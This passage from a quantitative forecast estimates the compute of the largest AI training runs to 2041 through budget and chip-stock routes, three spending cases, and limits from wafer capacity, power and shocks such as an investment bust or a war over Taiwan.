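| Doubling time | Year | FLOP per dollar | $10 billion run | $100 billion run | $1 trillion run |
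|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2030 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 2.0 × 10³⁰ |
| 2 years | 2035 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³¹ |
| 2 years | 2041 | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 9.1 × 10²⁹ | 9.1 × 10³⁰ | 9.1 × 10³¹ |
| 2.5 years | 2030 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2.5 years | 2035 | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 6.1 × 10²⁸ | 6.1 × 10²⁹ | 6.1 × 10³⁰ |
| 2.5 years | 2041 | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10³¹ |
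| 3 years | 2030 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 3 years | 2035 | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 4.0 × 10²⁸ | 4.0 × 10²⁹ | 4.0 × 10³⁰ |
| 3 years | 2041 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10³¹ |

The choice of budget changes the 2041 result by a factor of 100, compared with 5.7 for the choice between a two-year and a three-year doubling time. Even the wider range of 2.2 to 4.5 years gives only an 11-fold difference. At a three-year doubling time, a tenfold larger budget increases compute as much as ten years of hardware progress.

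A $10 billion run would cost 13 to 18 times as much as Grok 4 probably did. Cotra expected developers to spend $100 billion by 2040. A $1 trillion run would cost more than twice her cap of 1 per cent of US output, unless the economy grows much faster than it does now. Past growth in spending does little to narrow the range. According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the cost of large training runs grew by 26 to 151 per cent a year between 2015 and 2022. Over 15 years, the lower rate would multiply the budget by 32 and the higher one by a million.

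### The stock route

The second calculation is

**largest run = world stock × developer's share × run's share × peak speed × utilisation × duration**

One H100-equivalent running for 8.6 months at 35 per cent utilisation performs 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The training run uses one-twelfth of the world's chips, so every billion H100-equivalents in the world stock adds 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP to the run.

The size of the stock depends on how much the industry spends and what chips cost. In 2026, capital expenditure of $1 trillion and sales of 33 million H100-equivalents work out to $30,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power supply. If this cost halves every three years, it falls to $11,900 in 2030, $3,750 in 2035 and $940 in 2041.

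If the industry spends $1 trillion every year, it buys 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, then 42, 53, 67 and 84 million in the years from 2027 to 2030. The world would then have 279 million at the end of 2030, counting only chips sold in the previous five years. One-twelfth of them, 23 million, could perform 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 8.6 months.

### Three cases for spending

The flat case keeps industry spending at $1 trillion a year. Compute still grows, because each year's money buys better chips.

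In the ceiling case, spending rises to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2030, then grows by about 5 per cent a year to $2.6 trillion in 2041. This roughly follows the central figures for an economy that AI does not speed up.

The third case assumes that AI raises world economic growth to 10 per cent a year from 2030. Spending reaches $2.5 trillion in 2030 and then grows by 20 per cent a year to $18.6 trillion in 2041, about 5 per cent of a world output of $385 trillion. Some methods give far higher figures. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group behind AI 2027, assumes that the revenue of frontier AI companies keeps growing 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion, which takes it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group concedes there is "something silly" about this extrapolation, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled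 off. The GATE economic model implies that investing $25 trillion in AI today would be optimal, a result Epoch AI considers dubious.

The budget route assigns the run a share of the industry's spending equal to its share of the year's chip time. One-twelfth of the world's chips for 8.6 months is 6 per cent of a year's chip time, so the run's budget in the table is 6 per cent of that year's spending. FLOP per dollar doubles every three years in all three cases.

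| Case | Year | Industry spending | World stock, H100-equivalents | Cost of run | Largest run, budget route | Largest run, stock route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2030 | $1 trillion | 280 million | $60 billion | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Flat | 2035 | $1 trillion | 890 million | $60 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 5.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Flat | 2041 | $1 trillion | 3.5 billion | $60 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 × 10³⁰ |
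| Ceiling | 2030 | $1.5 trillion | 390 million | $90 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Ceiling | 2035 | $1.9 trillion | 1.6 billion | $116 billion | 4.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10³⁰ |
| Ceiling | 2041 | $2.6 trillion | 8.6 billion | $157 billion | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 5.6 × 10³⁰ |
| AI-driven growth | 2030 | $2.5 trillion | 530 million | $149 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| AI-driven growth | 2035 | $6.2 trillion | 4.3 billion | $370 billion | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 2.8 × 10³⁰ |
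| AI-driven growth | 2041 | $18.6 trillion | 51 billion | $1.1 trillion | 1.8 × 10³¹ | 3.3 × 10³¹ |

The cases differ by less than a factor of three in 2030, because they share most of their early spending. By 2041 the highest is 14 to 19 times the lowest. If AI also helped to design chips and FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.2 years, the budget-route result for the third case would be 3.5 times as large.

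### Why the two routes disagree

The stock route gives 1.8 to 2.4 times as much compute as the budget route. Most of the gap comes from the starting price. The budget route uses the rental price of an H100 during the 2026 shortage, which gives 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. In the flat case, the stock route implies about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of industry spending at 2026 prices.

The rent covers electricity, staff, interest and the rental company's profit, which capital expenditure leaves out. The stock route also assumes that buyers get current chips, and a GB200 performs about 1.6 times as many operations per dollar of ownership cost as an H100. An H100 owner gets 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and multiplying that by 1.6 gives 1.4 × 10¹⁸, close to the stock route's figure. The gap is smaller when spending grows, because the budget route charges the run at this year's level of spending, although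 the industry bought most of the stock in years when it spent less.

A developer that rents should therefore expect results near the budget route, and one that owns new chips should expect results near the stock route. The factor of 2.4 between the two routes equals almost four years of hardware progress at a three-year doubling time.

Both routes may also give too high a figure because they assume the largest run uses 24 per cent of its developer's yearly chip time (a third of the chips for 8.6 months). Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. With research using half of all chips, that is about 5 per cent of the total. A developer that still divided its chips this way in 2041 would train its largest model with about a fifth of the compute in the table, or 5 × 10²⁹ to 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in the ceiling case.

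### Whether anyone could build it

These runs need chip manufacturing capacity as well as money. If computing power per wafer rises by 15 per cent a year, the chips sold between 2037 and 2041 would take about 0.9 times 2025's advanced wafer capacity in the flat case, 2 times in the ceiling case and 13 times in the third. Chip makers have 15 years to add capacity, so a doubling is quite feasible. A 13-fold expansion would probably require them to build factories much faster than they do today.

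In this projection, FLOP per dollar rises by 26 per cent a year and computing power per wafer by only 15 per cent. Both can hold only if the full cost of buying and housing the chips from one wafer falls by three-quarters by 2041. Lower profit margins could account for part of that fall. If wafers and buildings don't get cheaper, the doubling time will be longer than three years.

An outside estimate for 2030 fits the two lower cases. The energy analysts Enverus project that chip makers will produce enough AI chips in 2030 to draw 25 gigawatts, with a range of 18 to 35 (EnergyNow, 2026). If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years from Hyperion's level in 2028 (0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent), chips sold in 2030 would draw about 22 gigawatts in the flat case, 33 in the ceiling case and 55 in the case with AI-driven growth. Enverus also expects AI's share of the work done by extreme ultraviolet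 machines, which print the finest patterns on wafers, to rise from 20–25 per cent in 2025 to about 30 per cent in 2030. Most of the growth would come from new machines, so AI would not need to take much capacity from phones and computers.

In 2041, the world's AI chips would need roughly 90, 210 and 1,160 gigawatts in the three cases, not counting cooling. AI 2027 puts the total generating capacity of the United States at 1,280 gigawatts in 2025, so the third case would need nearly that much. If efficiency doubled only every four years, the ceiling case would need about 530 gigawatts instead of 210.

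The largest run in the ceiling case would use about 17 gigawatts, one-twelfth of the 210. Even 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, is more than any existing industrial site uses, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The developer would have to divide the run among several sites.

Communication delays between chips might limit the size of the training run before money or power did. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that these delays would cap training runs on 2024 hardware at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 1 × 10³² FLOP. The ceiling case reaches the bottom of that range by 2041, and the third case reaches the middle. A developer that hit the cap could still use its remaining chips to run experiments, train separate models or serve customers.

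### When fivefold growth becomes unaffordable

Nobody could pay for training compute to grow fivefold every year until 2041, a total increase of 3 × 10¹⁰ times, but the budget route also shows roughly when the money would run out. The table assumes that the largest run of 2026 used 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within the range estimated for GPT-6 Astra. It extends the trend from there and calculates the cost of each run by dividing its compute by that year's FLOP per dollar, which is again assumed to double every three years.

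| Year | Run at fivefold growth | Cost | World output at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $2 billion | $120 trillion |
| 2030 | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $0.5 trillion | $135 trillion |
| 2035 | 2 × 10³³ FLOP | $490 trillion | $157 trillion |
| 2041 | 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP | $1.9 million trillion | $187 trillion |

The trend might continue until about 2030, although that would take an exceptionally expensive run. If it continued to 2035, a single run would cost three times what the world produces in a year. Even with a faster doubling time of two years, the 2041 run would cost about 1,800 times world output. The 10 per cent economic growth in the third case would only double world output by then.

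### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and shows how far the 2041 result moves between its low and high value.

| Input | Low | High | Change in the 2041 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2026 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4× |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 4.5 years | 2.2 years | 11× |
| Industry spending in 2041 | $1 trillion | $18.6 trillion | 19× |
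| Developer's share of the world's chips | 10% | 50% | 5× |
| Run's share of the developer's yearly chip time | 5% | 24% | 5× |
| Utilisation | 20% | 50% | 2.5× |

The run's budget is industry spending multiplied by the developer's share and the run's share. The low values give $5 billion and the high values give $2.2 trillion, a range of more than 400-fold. The hundredfold range in the first projection table therefore does not overstate the uncertainty.

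If every input took its low value, the largest run would use 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and if every input took its high value, 4 × 10³². Neither is likely. When errors are independent, some cancel, and the combined range is approximately

**log₁₀(combined range) = √(sum of the squared log₁₀ of each range)**

For the six inputs, this gives a combined range of 2.0 orders of magnitude, or about 100-fold. Setting every input to its geometric midpoint gives 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, so the combined range runs from about 2.5 × 10²⁹ to 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

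The true range is probably somewhat wider, because the inputs are correlated. High AI revenue would raise spending and also pay for chip research, so large budgets tend to coincide with fast hardware progress, and small budgets with slow progress.

### How other projections compare

AI 2027 forecast in April 2025 that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year and 100 million by the end of 2027. The first figure was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million, and the ceiling case gives about 112 million for the end of 2027. The forecast was less accurate about individual training runs. It projected that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would finish in February 2026 and one of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in March 2027. The highest plausible estimate for Astra, released in September 2026, is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

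The difference comes mainly from how much of its hardware a developer uses to train one model. AI 2027's forecast for the second run implies about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, while Astra's GPUs were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Other developers may have trained larger models in secret, but the known runs suggest that a forecast can be right about the world's stock of hardware and still overestimate the largest run severalfold.

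AI 2027 also projected that wafer shortages would slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, new computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. If that rate continued, the stock would reach 660 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than in any of the three cases. By 2041, yearly sales would reach 91 billion H100-equivalents. At $940 each, they would cost $85 trillion, nearly half of world output if the economy grew at its normal rate, so this trend would also have to end for lack of money.

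The same group's later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* assumes slower growth in the leading developer's compute and staff, and mentions possible limits from chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. This slower growth accounts for about one year of the total delay, of up to five years, in its median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Compute matters less in this model than in a forecast of FLOP alone, because better software accounts for most of the progress in most of its simulations.

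*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from 2025, describes a scenario close to the flat case. It projects a $140 billion training system in 2028 that could complete a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three and a half months. A system on the same trend would cost $770 billion in 2030, which the essay treats as out of reach unless AI has passed important capability thresholds by then. Without that spending, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, 1.4-fold a year, and would take until about 2050 to repeat the 2,000-fold rise projected for 2022 to 2028.

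Extending the essay's 1.4-fold annual growth rate gives 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2041, somewhat more than the 2.3 × 10³⁰ in the flat case. The essay assumes cheaper chips in 2028, at about $9,300 per H100-equivalent compared with $18,900 here, and faster progress afterwards. A reply to the essay instead multiplied growth in chip production (1.3-fold) by growth in hardware efficiency (1.2-fold) to get 1.56-fold a year, which would give 1.6 × 10³¹ in 2041. The essay's author answered that cutting suppliers' margins could provide a one-time saving of at most about 60 per cent of the cost, equivalent to 2.8 years of progress. That answer is persuasive for a fixed budget, since any extra chips produced still have to be bought.

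S&P Global (2026) projects that yearly revenue from AI infrastructure will rise from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. Revenue from 2026 through 2030 would be about $4.5 trillion, compared with total spending of $5 trillion in the flat case and $6.8 trillion in the ceiling case. The figures may not cover the same purchases, but the comparison does not suggest that the ceiling case is cautious.

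*AI Economy Timelines*, a model from a personal website, gives a much lower main projection of 6.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest training run of 2040, with a slow scenario of 7.8 × 10²⁷ and a fast one of 9.4 × 10²⁹. The largest run uses about 3 per cent of the world's yearly compute in the fast scenario and 0.1 per cent in the slow one, compared with 6 per cent in the three cases here. The model deserves little weight on its own, but it shows how strongly a long forecast depends on this share.

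Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is more optimistic about the near term and argues that current trends in compute, investment and energy can continue until 2030. If training compute grew fivefold each year from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, a training run in 2030 would use 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than twice the ceiling case. That run would cost $200 billion at the stock route's price and $500 billion at the budget route's.

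### What slower growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown would affect AI capabilities. It measures capabilities by time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation group METR had found that the time horizon at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

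In their model, a developer gets longer horizons from more training compute and from better algorithms, and finds better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If the share of compute used for each stays constant, it follows that

**future horizon growth = past horizon growth / past compute growth × future compute growth**

where growth means the rate of change of the logarithm. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

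The projection bases future compute on OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030 and assumes that growth continues at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Under these assumptions, compute follows its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. They would reach 80 per cent reliability on the same tasks seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

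Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. In the ceiling case, the largest run's compute doubles only every 2.5 years between 2030 and 2041. If research compute grows at that pace, the horizon would also double every 2.5 years, compared with every seven months in their data.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use the same algorithms. Models with more compute had longer horizons. The relation was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales and explained about 91 per cent of the variation within families. It flattened at the high end, though less so after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute.

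More recent progress fits the model less well. By the end of 2025, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the horizon seemed to be doubling about every four months, while OpenAI's compute had grown only slightly faster than before. One explanation is that developers rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning from a small base, which they can't do again. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't improve algorithms ever faster without more chips. If they could, slower compute growth would delay progress much less.

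### Shocks outside the trends

A lasting investment bust would eventually reduce compute roughly in proportion to spending. Suppose spending in the ceiling case drops to half its projected level in 2028 and stays there. By the stock route, the projection for the largest run in 2030 falls from 2.6 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the projection for 2041 falls from 5.6 × 10³⁰ to 2.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The reduction is proportionally smaller in 2030 because developers still have chips they bought before the bust.

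A temporary bust could have almost no effect on the computing power available in 2041. Chips last five years in this calculation, so if spending returned to its old path by 2037, the stock of chips in 2041 would be the same as without the bust. Cancelled factories and lost chip research would slow the recovery. But chips would be cheap during the bust, and a developer that still had money could buy a larger share of them.

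War over Taiwan could do more damage, because the lost factories could not be replaced quickly, even with enough money. AI 2027 puts TSMC's share of advanced AI chip production at about 90 per cent. If new supply fell by 90 per cent from 2031 to 2035, about the time needed to build new fabs elsewhere, and owners kept their old chips running, the stock in 2035 would be about 570 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.6 billion. The largest run would use 3.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10³⁰. If sales then resumed at the level projected for 2031, the run of 2041 would use 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a quarter of what it would use without a war. These estimates leave out damage to the wider economy and to the supply of memory, so the real loss could be larger.

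Governments or developers could also limit training deliberately. Epoch AI considers changes in how societies coordinate AI development, including a change in investors' mood, among the most credible reasons compute might depart from its trend before 2030. A two-year pause in large runs would not reduce compute in 2041 if developers kept buying chips, because the first run after the pause could use the whole enlarged stock. If they also stopped buying chips for those two years and then resumed where they had left off, the 2041 run in the ceiling case would fall from 5.6 × 10³⁰ to about 3.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

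A voluntary limit by one company would matter less, because a competitor would then train the largest model. If that competitor had 15 per cent of the world's chips, compared with the leader's 25, the largest training run would use 40 per cent less compute.

A binding international cap on the size of runs would make the other inputs irrelevant as long as every developer obeyed it. But better chips would make a fixed cap steadily easier to break. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $8 billion in 2030 and $600 million in 2041 by the budget route. Spread over 8.6 months, it would need about 340 megawatts of chips in 2030, comparable to a very large data centre today. In 2041 it would need only about 20 megawatts, which would be much harder for inspectors to find.
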